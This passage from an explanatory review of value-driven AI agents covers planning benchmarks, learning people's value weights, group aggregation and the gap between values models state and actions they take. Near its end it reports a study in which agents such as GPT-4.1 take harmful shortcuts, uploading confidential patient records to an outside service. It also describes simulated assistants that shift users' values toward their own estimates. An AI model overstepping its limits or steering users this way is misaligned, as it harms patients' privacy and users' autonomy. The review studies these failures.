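| ReAct | One subgoal at a time | 7.6 | 0.81 |
| Reflexion | A whole plan, repaired after failures | 11.5 | 0.76 |
| Plan-and-Solve | A whole plan, never revised | 11.8 | 0.79 |
| D2A | The best of three whole plans | 11.9 | 0.75 |
| ValuePlanner | A criticised plan, revised after each subgoal | 17.1 | 0.80 |
| ValuePlanner without revision | A criticised plan, never revised | 18.3 | – |

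ValuePlanner gained far more value than the other agents, but its actions reflected the persona's priorities no more clearly than the simple ReAct agent's actions did. Value gain is a running total, so an agent can raise it by fitting in more worthwhile activities, whereas alignment with the persona's priorities depends on how the agent divides its effort among the values.

Criticism before acting accounted for about nine tenths of ValuePlanner's lead over D2A. ValuePlanner's gain was 12.4 with no rounds of criticism, barely above D2A's, and rose to 14.6 with two rounds and 17.1 with four.

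Revision during the run did not raise the score. The agent without it gained 1.2 points more, a small difference compared with the spread of 7 to 8 points between runs. Reflexion and Plan-and-Solve differ only in whether the agent repairs its plan after a failure, and repair brought no higher gain there either. Revision did reduce ValuePlanner's rate of failed actions from 5.1% to 3.0%. Zhang and colleagues also credit it with more coherent plans and fewer needless trips, but they did not measure these effects.

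The experiment is stronger evidence for good planning than for adaptation. Its description mentions no visitors, breakages or other outside events, and a good plan rarely goes out of date in a home where only the agent changes anything. Researchers could test plan revision properly by breaking the tap or sending a guest to the door halfway through a run, then comparing the two versions of the agent.

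There is better evidence that the agent fits its plans to its starting state. In one comparison, a persona that prized achievement slept first when exhausted, then turned to its projects. In another, two personas started in the same state, and the pleasure-loving one relaxed while the house-proud one cleaned. These are selected examples, but they show that both the weights and the circumstances affect what the agent does.

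The scoring also somewhat favours ValuePlanner, because its critic tries to maximise the same weighted sum that the evaluator later computes, using the same definitions of the values. The other agents received those definitions too, but had no critic to improve their plans. In a small check, 13 people compared pairs of runs, and their preferences correlated strongly with GPT-5's scores. A second check collected three human judgements on each of 16 ValuePlanner runs. People guessed the order of the persona's values better than chance, but they did not judge the other agents' runs, so the check does not show whether ValuePlanner's priorities were easier to recognise.

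The value system's definitions of environmental security and stewardship also overlap. Both mention keeping the home orderly, so tidying a room counts towards both values. Zhang and colleagues present the values' tendency to rise together as evidence that the model captures Schwartz's idea of compatible values, but the definitions build in some of that tendency.

Finally, the agent knows only the objects and properties that its designers listed. For example, it cannot discover that a bowl could serve as a lid. Such a home assistant could replan around ice only if its designers had already given it a symbol for ice.

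### When a value becomes pressing

Psychologists describe the other kind of change by distinguishing *value traits*, a person's lasting priorities, from *value states*, the values active at a particular moment. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* explains that this distinction reconciles Schwartz's claim that values hold across situations with his claim that they influence action when the context makes them relevant. For example, the woman's concern for safety can be a stable trait even if she rarely thinks about it in July.

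According to *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a person's value state, meaning the values active during a judgement, predicts their choice at that moment especially well. The study also found that using a language model temporarily shifts people's reported priorities towards more personal concerns. An assistant that discusses the walk with the woman could therefore change which values feel pressing to her.

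The simplest way to represent this is to multiply each lasting weight by the value's current relevance, much as ValuePilot does with its scenario scaling. But this can count the same danger twice. The ratings for the icy evening already include the danger of a fall. If the agent also doubles the weight of safety to 0.8 because of the ice, keeping the door locked rises from −0.24 to 0 and ties with simply unlocking it. A designer should change the weights only when what the woman cares about has changed, such as after her neighbour's accident, and let the ratings account for the ice.

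Telling a language model about a person's current state may not be enough to change its predictions much. In the bachelor's thesis *Can Social Concepts Support Value Conflict Resolution in Language Models?*, Biro (2026) gave two small Gemma models generated dilemmas and asked them what a person would do. Some prompts included a profile of the person's current needs, such as safety or belonging, but these profiles changed the predictions only modestly.

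### The Context-Value-Action architecture

In *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, a team led by a different Zhang (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to learn the link between context and values from records of human behaviour. To introduce the problem, they asked GPT-4o to play a tired computer professional who rates self-direction at 0.9 and has spent the day sitting at a desk and eating badly. GPT-4o could choose to go to the gym, eat again, sleep or meet friends at a bar. With hedonism at 0.5 or below, it chose the gym almost every time in 100 trials, and at 0.6 it still chose the gym 93% of the time.

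Zhang and colleagues argue that real people with these values would often rest, because exhaustion activates hedonism and suppresses self-direction. This is plausible, but the example includes no human answers, and they call it preliminary.

Their architecture separates proposing an action from choosing one:

1. A generator, based on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, receives the context and the person's value profile and proposes several actions. It has trained on records of what real users did.
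2. A verifier, which is a separate network, scores each proposal. It uses the context to decide how much attention to give each of Schwartz's ten values, then combines the result with the proposed action.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest score.

The separation should prevent a language model from approving its own stereotypes. The value profiles came from GPV, which scores statements in people's own texts. To train the verifier, the researchers sampled five proposals for each context and ranked them by how closely their wording matched the user's real behaviour. The verifier learned to score the closest proposal above the furthest, so it never learned from anyone's judgement of whether an action served their values. A proposed restaurant review could resemble the real one in wording but give a different opinion of the food.

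### Results on recorded behaviour

CVABench, the accompanying test, contains about 1.1 million records from 15,571 users. About four fifths of the records are visits that people logged on Foursquare, and the rest include restaurant and business reviews from Yelp and comments from Reddit. The researchers kept 10% of the users out of training and tested the agents on them. The prompted agents in the table ran on GPT-4o-mini, and each figure in their column is the best result among them.

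| Measure | Best prompted agent | Trained generator alone | With the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star rating correct | 43% | 43% | 47% |
| Sentiment of review correct | 38% | 33% | 36% |
| Sentiment of Reddit comment correct | 40% | 52% | 53% |
| Type of next place correct | 5% | 23% | 32% |
| Length of stay, squared error (lower is better) | 2.87 | 2.96 | 2.77 |

The full system scored best on most measures, but not on the sentiment of reviews, and one prompted agent came closer than it did to real reviewers' use of adjectives. The biggest gain was in predicting where people went next. Two thirds of that gain came from training the generator on records of where people went. The verifier added nine points on this task, four on star ratings and one on Reddit comments.

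The prompted agents had access to each user's own history but were not trained on other users' records. GPT-4o-mini is also several generations old, so the gap may be smaller with a current model.

The system also came closer than the prompted agents to matching how much real users differ from one another. Averaged over the ten values, its simulated people varied 1% more than real users, compared with 7% more for the closest prompted agent. However, a small average difference does not show that the variation is right for each value. The role-playing agent's simulated people varied only 10% too much overall, but they varied two and a half times as much as real users on achievement and a quarter as much on benevolence.

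### Whether the verifier tracks pressing values

Zhang and colleagues interpret the verifier's attention weights as showing which values a context activates. The evidence for this is mixed. The average weights were about the same in three Reddit communities, one for debating opinions, one for sharing unpopular opinions and one for explaining things simply. One might expect larger differences if context strongly activated different values.

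The researchers then charted single words, and each word lines up with one value. Almost any data would form this diagonal, because the chart rescales every word so that its strongest value equals 1 and then sorts the words by that value. More persuasively, the verifier's internal arrangement of the values moved closer to Schwartz's circle during training, from a score of 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match. That analysis excluded power and security because their measurements were unstable, and security is one of the values at stake at the front door.

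The accuracy results also do not show whether the gain comes from modelling activated values or simply from picking proposals that resemble real behaviour, because the researchers added the verifier as a whole. Testing a verifier that received the value profile but not the context would help to separate these explanations.

*What People Almost Did* (2026) argues that different reasoning can produce the same behaviour, so a simulation can match what people do and still misrepresent why they do it. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) gives an example from product research. One person doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect well enough, but a language model simulating such a person might count those ingredients in the product's favour because the advertisement presented them that way. Using generated reasons often made predictions of people's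 choices worse.

### More reasoning, less variety

Unexpectedly, the more the prompted agents in CVABench reasoned about values, the more extreme and more alike their simulated people became.

"Reasoning" here means repeated selection. GPT-4o-mini first writes an action. In each round, it adds two alternatives, rates how well each candidate satisfies the person's values, and keeps the best one.

| Rounds of reasoning | Variation between simulated people, compared with real people | Extra distance from neutral |
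|---|---|---|
| 0 | 107% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.08 |
| 4 | 59% | 0.08 |
| 8 | 51% | 0.09 |

The last column shows how much further from neutral the simulated group's average position was than the real group's, on a scale from −1 to 1. Both columns show averages over the ten values.

Suppose most people in a group like novelty a little, some more than others. If an agent always keeps the review that best expresses a liking for novelty, everyone seems enthusiastic about it, and the differences between them shrink. After eight rounds, the agent has picked the best of 17 candidates by this standard. Much of the narrowing may therefore come from this selection, and other kinds of longer thinking might not have the same effect.

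The loss of variety was also uneven across values. After eight rounds, simulated people varied only 1% as much as real people on benevolence, but they still varied more than real people on security, conformity and tradition. The average shift towards the extremes was modest. The paper labels its measure of variation as variance in one place and standard deviation in another, which affects the size of the loss but not its direction.

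The full system, which uses the verifier to select proposals, improved for about four rounds and then levelled off. Zhang and colleagues compare this to the limits of human deliberation. A simpler explanation is that the verifier sometimes scores proposals too highly, and a longer search finds more of these overrated proposals.

### Newer models and other kinds of reasoning

Newer models still simulate people who are too alike. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from one real person's background and answers to 21 questions about values. They compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with that person's own. The profile explained 2.4 times as much variation in GPT-5-mini's answers as in the real people's, and 3.2 times as much in Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Values accounted for more than half of the explained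 variation for Gemini and about seven tenths for GPT-5-mini, but only a third for people. A model that relies this heavily on a value profile gives too little weight to everything else that affects a decision, including the situation.

The strongest model does not necessarily simulate people most realistically. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) tested three models on American political opinions and found that GPT-6.1-Sol exaggerated partisanship the most. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), when GPT-6-sol played two personas with the same sex, age group, education and region, they chose the same pair of answers 46 to 47% of the time. Real people with matching backgrounds did so at most 7.6% of the time. One possible cause is the training that makes models helpful and safe. *SimBench* (2025), a test of 45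 models, found a trade-off between this training and the ability to simulate diverse opinions.

None of these comparisons isolates reasoning, and studies that do so disagree about its effect. Suchecki and Florès cite work by the Pew Research Center in which AI answers matched people's survey answers about equally often at low, medium and high reasoning effort. In *OmniSimulator*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that switching on a model's built-in reasoning barely helped it predict what users of a short-video app would do. But training a small model on examples of structured reasoning that fitted real users' behaviour raised its average score by 34%. The reasoning steps covered the user's background, current state, interest in the content and way of deciding.

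Reasoning can make agents' choices less uniform. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), simulated drivers all received the same warning. Without reasoning, 219 of 250 avoided the same road, taking it in at most a tenth of the rounds. All 250 took it more often than that when they reasoned.

Agents can take varied steps and still reach the same result. In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) had five agents negotiate a regulation over fifteen turns. In one scenario with reasoning switched on, DeepSeek V3.2 made concessions in 93% of runs and never followed the same path twice. Yet all 135 runs with reasoning, across the models and scenarios, ended without agreement. The polarisation in CVABench is therefore a reason for caution about repeatedly selecting the action that best expresses a set of values, but it does not show that reasoning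 in general makes simulated people more extreme.

### Imitating people and serving them

CVABench gives an agent the record of what a user did up to some point, and the agent predicts the next step. The following test uses the real record again, whatever the agent predicted. If the agent wrongly sends a tired person to the gym, later tests don't show that person more tired or objecting. CVABench therefore measures prediction, but an agent acting in the world would also have to deal with the results of its own choices.

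Accurate prediction can also be the wrong aim. Suppose the woman's records from last winter show that she stayed in on every icy evening because her daughter kept the door locked. An agent that imitates her would predict another evening at home, and acting on that prediction would continue a restriction she may never have wanted. Records of behaviour reflect habits, lapses and lack of choice as well as values. Zhang and colleagues deliberately preserve some human imperfections for realism, and acknowledge that agents trained on Reddit may reproduce its toxic or biased content.

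The two aims also call for different amounts of variety in decisions. A simulation of a thousand tired workers should send some to the gym and others to bed. An assistant for one worker could reasonably recommend the same thing on a hundred identical evenings, if that is what the worker would want on reflection. Exaggerating a value is a fault in both cases. For example, an assistant that turns a moderate concern for safety into an overriding one would keep the woman indoors far too often.

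### Context that should make no difference

An agent's decisions should change if there is ice on the pavement, but not if its instructions call the job writing a report instead of writing a message. Language models often fail to make this distinction. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options, either with no setting or as part of writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. These settings changed the choices far more than rewording the prompt did.

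In one experiment, the models compared outcomes such as saving lives in different regions. Their broad priorities stayed similar across settings, but the rate at which they traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. A change that large would easily reverse a close decision. In a second experiment, on preferences between countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting of the five models and the small Llama 3.1 8B was the least, so being more capable did not make a model more stable.

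*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) likewise found that describing a situation shifts a model's expressed values in a consistent direction and does not just add noise. Averaging answers over several runs would therefore not remove the effect.

Keeping the weights in a separate component gives only partial protection, because a language model may still supply the ratings. A designer could check the home assistant by changing one thing at a time. The safety ratings should change when the ice melts, but not when only the request's heading changes from "message to daughter" to "care report".

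## How can an agent learn a person's or a group's value priorities?

The home assistant has so far used weights of 0.6 for independence and 0.4 for safety, which nobody measured. It would have to infer the woman's real weights from what she says or does. It would also have to learn what counts as safe on her street, because it can't apply a weight on safety without being able to identify safe actions.

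### What an agent can learn from

A questionnaire asks people directly how much each value matters to them. ValuePilot got its ratings this way. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) reports the criticism that such questionnaires are incomplete and ignore context. For example, the woman might rate safety as very important while thinking of burglars, and the agent would then apply her answer to ice.

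People choose between options in a particular situation, but they can make the same choice for different reasons. In an example from Liscio and colleagues, someone might install solar panels for sustainability, to save money, for both reasons or for neither. Choices also depend on the options available. If the woman can only choose between a locked door and a walk alone, her choice can't show that she would have liked company.

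The reasons people give can help distinguish these motives. Liscio and colleagues rely on the philosopher Scheffler's view that people who value something treat it as a reason when they deliberate, so the value should appear in their explanation. This approach fails when people act from habit or give the reason that sounds best. For example, the woman may say she needs milk when she mostly wants to get out of the house.

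Observed behaviour is plentiful and takes no effort from the person, but it includes mistakes. If the woman stays in on a frosty night, she may care a great deal about safety, or she may care moderately and overestimate how icy it is. Liscio and colleagues cite an argument by Mindermann and Armstrong that, without further assumptions, an observer cannot work out both what people want and how rationally they pursue it.

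### Combining choices with reasons

In spring 2020, the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked residents about its energy policy. Each of 1,376 people divided 100 points among six options, and 876 of them explained at least one of their choices. Annotators marked the values in these explanations, and Liscio and colleagues compared ways of ranking the five most common values for each person.

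The simplest method uses only a person's choices. It links a value to an option if at least 20 explanations in the whole survey made that link, then scores each value by adding up the points the person gave to the options linked to it. Cost-effectiveness was linked to all six options, so it scored 100 points for everyone and ranked first or joint first whatever they chose.

A second method uses the person's reasons to correct the links between options and values. If the person cites one value as the reason for supporting an option, the method removes that option's links to any values that ranked higher than the cited one, and recounts the points. It then uses the reasons to break ties. For example, a resident might give 60 points to letting residents generate their own energy, because people should decide for themselves, and 40 to building a few large plants, because this spares the landscape.

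| Value | Points from choices alone | Points after using reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 40 |
| Nature and landscape | 100 | 40 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 60 | 60 |

The tie-break improves the ranking by putting self-determination first and nature above cost-effectiveness. But leadership and cooperation still rank above nature, even though the resident mentioned nature and not the other two. Leadership and cooperation keep their points because they started level with self-determination, and the method removes only values that ranked above it. The full method also has a step for reasons that conflict across options, but that step does not change the ranking here.

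To test the methods, two evaluators read residents' choices and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each resident. The full method matched their judgements 2.64 times as often as using choices alone did, and counting the values in residents' reasons did almost as well. This result covers only the 122 comparisons on which the evaluators agreed, out of 269 that both judged. The comparisons were hard because the researchers picked values that the methods had ranked differently. Nobody asked the residents which values mattered more to them, so the study shows that the program's interpretation of a survey is similar to that of two informed people. This is weaker evidence than a match with the residents' own account of their values.

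Liscio and colleagues also tested a rule for deciding whom to ask for clarification. The rule picks the people whose choices and reasons conflict most, and the program then checks whether it has interpreted their reasons correctly. In a simulation that used the existing annotations as answers, this worked no better than picking people at random. The rule tended to pick people who had written very little, so their answers probably gave the program little information.

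### Learning what a value means

More recent work divides the problem into two learning tasks. In their 2026 paper on individual agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues first learn what each value means in a particular setting, expressed as a score for every action. They then learn how much weight each person gives to each value's scores.

Behaviour alone is a poor guide to meaning. If someone who cares only about safety always picks route A over routes B and C, an observer learns that A is safest but not whether B is safer than C. The first task therefore uses comparisons, in which people say how much better one course of action is than another with respect to a single value. The program fits these with the Bradley-Terry model, where *R* is the total score of a course of action on that value:

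*p(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))*

If A and B score the same, *p* is 0.5. If A scores −0.2 and B scores −0.6, *p* is about 0.60. The program compares *p* with the human answer *y*, which runs from 0 (B is far better) to 1 (A is far better), and adjusts the scores to make this penalty as small as possible:

*penalty = −[y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]*

For an answer of 0.8, the penalty is smallest when A scores 1.39 more than B.

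The answers need to be graded because the order of the options on each value isn't enough to determine whether any weights could produce a person's overall ranking. In their 2025 paper on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues show this with three options. The first scores 1 on one value and 0 on the other, the second scores the reverse, and the third lies between them on both. Suppose a person ranks them first, second, third. If the third option scores 0.3 on both values, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 produce this ranking, with totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. If it scores 0.3 and 0.7, the order on each value is the same, but no weights can produce the ranking because the third option's total always falls between the other two.

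The 2026 experiments used two simulated settings. In one, firefighters in a burning building balance professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives at all costs). In the other, drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network and care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. After training on 10,000 comparisons for each firefighting value and 7,000 for each driving value, the program's scores predicted more than 98% of preferences between random courses of action in the firefighting setting and all of them in the driving setting. The driving task was easy because each value corresponded to a single measurement, such as fuel use or travel time. The simulation also supplied exact graded answers, which people cannot give. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest approximating these answers with ratings on a scale.

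### Learning weights from behaviour

The second task uses inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. The version in the 2026 paper goes through these steps:

1. The program guesses the person's weights and uses them to combine the learned value scores into one reward for every action.
2. It predicts how someone with those weights would behave, giving a higher probability to actions that lead to more reward.
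3. It counts how often the predicted behaviour includes each action in each situation, and compares these counts with the person's actual behaviour.
4. It adjusts the weights to shrink the difference, then repeats the process.

For each value, the adjustment is:

*new weight = old weight − step size × (predicted total score − observed total score)*

If the predicted driver saves more fuel than the real one, for example, the weight of sustainability goes down.

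In the firefighter simulation, the program recovered every weight to within about 0.002. In the driving simulation, it reproduced the routes of all ten simulated drivers, but often with the wrong weights. One driver's weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency. The program estimated them as 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, wrongly giving some weight to sustainability, because roads that save time also tend to save fuel. Another driver, who weighted all three values equally, had almost the same average fuel use, comfort and travel time as the first.

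The wrong weights still predicted 95% of the first driver's preferences between random routes, so the mistake would rarely matter on this network. It could matter much more if a new road were fast but wasted fuel. Real drivers would also be harder to learn from. The simulated drivers followed their weights perfectly, and the program had access to their complete decision rules, whereas an agent would normally see only a sample of trips.

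### Two sets of weights for the same choices

The home assistant could easily face the same problem. Suppose it also considers stimulation (novelty and excitement), which is next to independence on Schwartz's circle, so outings often serve both. It has two candidate sets of weights. Set A gives 0.6 to independence, 0.1 to stimulation and 0.3 to safety, while set B swaps the first two weights. The ratings are invented.

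| Option | Independence | Stimulation | Safety | Score with A | Score with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the shop | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Sit in the garden | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Stay indoors | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Take a taxi alone to the usual shop | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Let her daughter plan a trip somewhere new | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.01 | 0.54 |

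If the woman has only ever chosen among the first three options, observing more of the same choices would not distinguish A from B. One question that would help is whether she would rather take a taxi alone to the usual shop or go somewhere new that her daughter has picked. Choosing the taxi would suggest A, and choosing the new place would suggest B. An agent can look for such questions by searching for the pair of options where its candidate weights give the most different predictions about her choice.

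It also helps to ask about the actions the agent is considering. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* tested this with 15 simulated firefighters. One program learned from a fixed set of comparisons. Another kept trying out behaviour and asking the firefighters to compare the results. The first predicted 91.5% of their preferences and the second 96.8%. The gap was much larger on a measure of how well the resulting behaviour served the two values, where the first scored 0 and the second about 39, close to the 40.5 of a program that had the true value scores. An agent can therefore predict most of a person's preferences and still act badly if its few errors concern the actions it chooses.

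### Finding groups with similar priorities

Learning one person's weights takes many answers, so an agent that serves thousands of people might learn the priorities of groups instead. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2025) tried this on real data from 388 Swiss train travellers, each of whom had chosen between two routes nine times. They assumed that three values guided the choices: saving time, saving money and comfort.

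The program starts with a provisional set of weights for each group. It assigns every traveller to the group whose weights best match their choices, refits each group's weights to its members, and repeats these two steps. Meanwhile, it refines the shared meanings of the three values. Random changes to the groups help it escape poor solutions.

With a single group, the learned weights matched 80.7% of choices, or about 7.3 of each person's nine. With three groups, they matched 84.5%, or about 7.6. About 262 travellers were in a group that cared mostly about comfort, 88 in one that put time first and 38 in one that put cost first. The program had no information about why people were travelling, yet business travellers made up 23% of the time group and 9% of the whole sample. Shoppers were about twice as common in the cost group as in the whole sample. This suggests that the groups reflect real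 differences, though perhaps more between kinds of trip than between people's lasting values.

The single group's weights went almost entirely to comfort, partly because of how the researchers had defined it. A route counted as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains. In 28% of comparisons, one route had fewer changes but the other had more frequent trains, so the program could count either as more comfortable. It probably used this freedom to fit choices that had other causes. When the researchers let the program change the definitions of all three values, the match rose to 89.5%, but its definition of saving time agreed with actual travel times in only 64% of comparisons. An agent that showed a person such a weight on "time" could mislead them about what it measures.

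A model that did not use values fitted 96.4% of the choices, even though it treated all the travellers as one person. It may have partly memorised the data, since the paper reports no separate test set. Still, the gap suggests that three simple values with fixed weights leave out much of what affects a choice of train. The program also used as many groups as it was allowed, up to twelve, so its results cannot show how many groups there really are.

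### What a minority loses

Sometimes an agent has to make one decision for a whole group. Suppose ten people share a front door. Eight give independence a weight of 0.7 and two give it 0.2, with the rest on safety. The table shows three ways to choose a shared weight and what the agent would do on the icy evening under each, using the earlier ratings of the three plans.

| Rule for the shared weight | Independence | Distance from each of the eight | Distance from each of the two | Plan chosen |
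|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total distance | 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 | Unlock |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Unlock, ring family if late |
| Smallest maximum distance | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Unlock, ring family if late |

Under the first rule, the minority's weights have no effect on the result, and they wouldn't even if the minority gave independence no weight at all. The phone call would raise each minority member's fit score from −0.32 to −0.04 and lower each majority member's only from 0.38 to 0.36. The rule doesn't account for this trade-off because it compares only people's weights, not the plans.

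The average leads to the same choice as adding up everyone's fit scores for each plan. Such sums can favour small groups with very strong opinions, according to *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), which compares them with the Nash product. The Nash product multiplies people's scores, so a very low score for anyone counts heavily against a plan. Requiring each person's weights to add up to 1 reduces the problem with sums, because nobody can gain influence by rating everything as vital.

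In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches using the value systems of the 876 Dutch residents. They measured how far a shared value system was from each person's own. Minimising the total distance left some residents with a very poor match. Minimising the largest distance treated people more equally, but gave most of them a worse match than the researchers' own method did.

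That method allows several agreements. Each person's value system gradually moves towards those of similar people, while a pull back towards the original limits the change. Two people stay connected only while the difference between their value systems is within both people's tolerance. The residents formed 45, 8, 3 or 1 groups, depending on the tolerance. Smaller groups matched their members better. But the researchers set the tolerance themselves and gave everyone the same one, so the study does not show how far real residents would compromise. The municipality would also still have to choose a policy. When there were eight groups, one ranked becoming a major energy supplier first and another ranked it last.

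### Telling a lasting change from a passing one

After her neighbour's accident, the woman stays in for a week. Her values may have changed, or she may be shaken and feel differently soon. The agent may have misread the situation, or its own warnings may have discouraged her from going out. Each explanation calls for a different response, but the record of her choices looks the same in every case.

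*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) separates changes by speed. Circumstances can change between one decision and the next, the people an agent serves and their values change more slowly, and a society's values change over years or centuries. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) adds that people often compromise on their values briefly but tend to return to them. It gives the example of an employee who values transparency but withholds information from a client during negotiations because a manager asks. An agent should therefore be slow to change its lasting weights, and should check whether a new pattern continues after the circumstances that prompted it end.

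A cautious agent is slow to adjust to lasting changes, though. Suppose the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the woman's latest apparent weight every week. If her weight on independence permanently drops from 0.6 to 0.4, the estimate takes about seven weeks to cover half the distance. If the agent moves halfway each week, it catches up quickly, but one bad week also moves the estimate halfway towards that week's apparent weight.

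Evidence from other situations can help the agent find errors. A lasting change in how much she values safety should also affect how she uses the stairs or whether she carries her phone. If only her choices about the door have changed, the agent should first consider that its ratings for the door may be wrong or that it may have missed a fact, such as a broken handrail. It could also ask her whether its conclusion is right.

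The agent's own influence is the hardest cause to detect, because it can make the agent's estimates look more accurate. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) simulates assistants that update their estimate of a user's values while also shifting those values towards the estimate. In a simplified example, the woman's weight on independence is 0.6 and the assistant's estimate is 0.4. Each week, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards her weight, and the assistant's advice moves her weight a twentieth of the way towards the estimate. The two converge at about 0.53. The estimate is then correct, but only because the advice has moved her weight a third of the way towards the original estimate.

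To check for this, the agent could record its advice alongside her choices, give no advice on some evenings, and compare her choices on evenings with and without advice. This would reveal immediate effects better than slow ones, since months of advice may still affect her on an evening when it gives none. A questionnaire from before she started using the agent would give a better baseline.

None of the learning experiments described here tested whether an agent can tell these causes apart. The simulated drivers and firefighters kept the same weights throughout, and the Swiss and Dutch data do not follow people's values over time. Personas played by language models are not a ready substitute for such data. By the stricter of two measures in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), only 1.9% of the personas played by GPT-4o and 6.4% of those played by a small Gemma model changed their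 overall value position after their first two conversations. The study does not claim that these conversations reproduce how people's values change. A first test could use simulated people whose weights change at known times, and add passing moods, faulty ratings and pressure from the agent's advice. Researchers could then count how often the agent identifies the right cause.

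## Do language-model agents act on the values they state or are given?

Suppose the home assistant runs entirely on a language model, with no separate component that computes fit scores. Its designer writes the woman's priorities into its instructions, with independence ahead of safety, and tests the model with a questionnaire. The model answers that independence matters more, but it may still keep the door locked on the icy evening.

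Questions in a questionnaire name the value they are about, but an agent has to notice for itself when a value such as independence is at stake. Acting on a value also usually means giving up something else, which agreeing with it does not require. An agent may read a weather report, check a calendar and send a message before it decides, and each result can change its choice. Finally, questionnaire answers come from the model alone, while the agent also has a harness with its own instructions and tools.

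What people say they value is also an imperfect guide to what they do. Psychologists call this the *value-action gap* and have studied it in areas such as recycling.

### Stated values and chosen actions

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) uses a test called ValueActionLens to compare the values language models state with the actions they choose. The test has 132 settings, which pair each of 12 countries with each of 11 topics, such as health, work and religion. In each setting, the model plays a person from that country and rates its agreement with each of 56 values from Schwartz's work, such as "loyal", "wealth" and "choosing own goals". Separately, it chooses between two written actions for each value, one that fits agreement with the value and one that fits disagreement. The researchers used eight wordings of each task and averaged the answers.

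The results by country cover the seven models below. The results by topic cover six, with Qwen in place of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. A mismatch in the table means the model's statement and its chosen action pointed in opposite directions. The last column averages the scores for the twelve countries.

| Model | Mismatches | Agreed with the value, chose against it | Disagreed with the value, chose for it | Alignment rate (F1) |
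|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.2% | 626 | 427 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.7% | 802 | 284 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.0% | 903 | 203 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.5% | 415 | 729 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.1% | 497 | 695 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 16.3% | 789 | 413 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.2% | 36 | 1,385 | 0.18 |

The alignment rate is an F1 score that treats disagreement as the positive label, so it ignores every case where the model both agreed with a value and chose the matching action. These cases are the majority, because models agreed with about 70 to 80% of the values. Claude Sonnet 4's statements and choices matched in 85% of cases, even though its alignment rate was 0.41. They matched slightly more often than GPT-4o-mini's, although GPT-4o-mini had a much higher alignment rate.

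Models also erred in different directions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors mostly involved rejecting a value and then choosing an action that expressed it, while Claude Sonnet 4's mostly involved endorsing a value and then choosing an action that went against it.

All seven models had lower average F1 scores for the six African and Asian countries than for the five in North America and Europe, with gaps from under 0.02 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.11 for Llama. GPT-4o-mini's scores ranged from 0.47 for the Philippines to 0.67 for the United States. By topic, its scores ranged from 0.50 on leisure to 0.65 on health, and DeepSeek-R1's ranged from 0.37 on national identity to 0.61 on work. GPT-4o-mini's statements and choices were close for most values, but "independent" and "choosing own goals" had some of the larger gaps.

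Some of the mismatches may come from the test itself. A language model wrote the actions, and when 27 people checked a sample of 90, they judged 88% to express the intended stance. The remaining 12% is not far below the mismatch rates in the table. The actions can also be extreme. In one case about religion in the United States, a model agreed with loyalty but chose to criticise fellow believers publicly when it disagreed with them, as many loyal people would, instead of giving them "unwavering support" every time.

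Picking a written action is still answering a question. Shen and colleagues found that models give inconsistent answers to two kinds of question, but they did not observe an agent acting. Newer studies give the agent tools and observe how it uses them.

### Judging, choosing and doing

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, put agents in situations where nobody asks for anything harmful, but a harmful shortcut is available. In one, staff at an overwhelmed hospital are pressing an agent for summaries of patient records. The agent can do the job properly with a tool that summarises records, or use another tool to upload confidential records to an outside service to speed things up.

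With GPT-4.1, the researchers also presented the situations in two simpler formats, which makes it possible to compare the model's judgement with its behaviour.

| What GPT-4.1 had to do | Risky result |
|---|---|
| Judge whether the risky action was ethical | Called it ethical in 3.25% of cases |
| Choose between the risky action and a safe one | Chose the risky one in 13.5% |
| Carry out the task with tools | Took a risky action in 20% |

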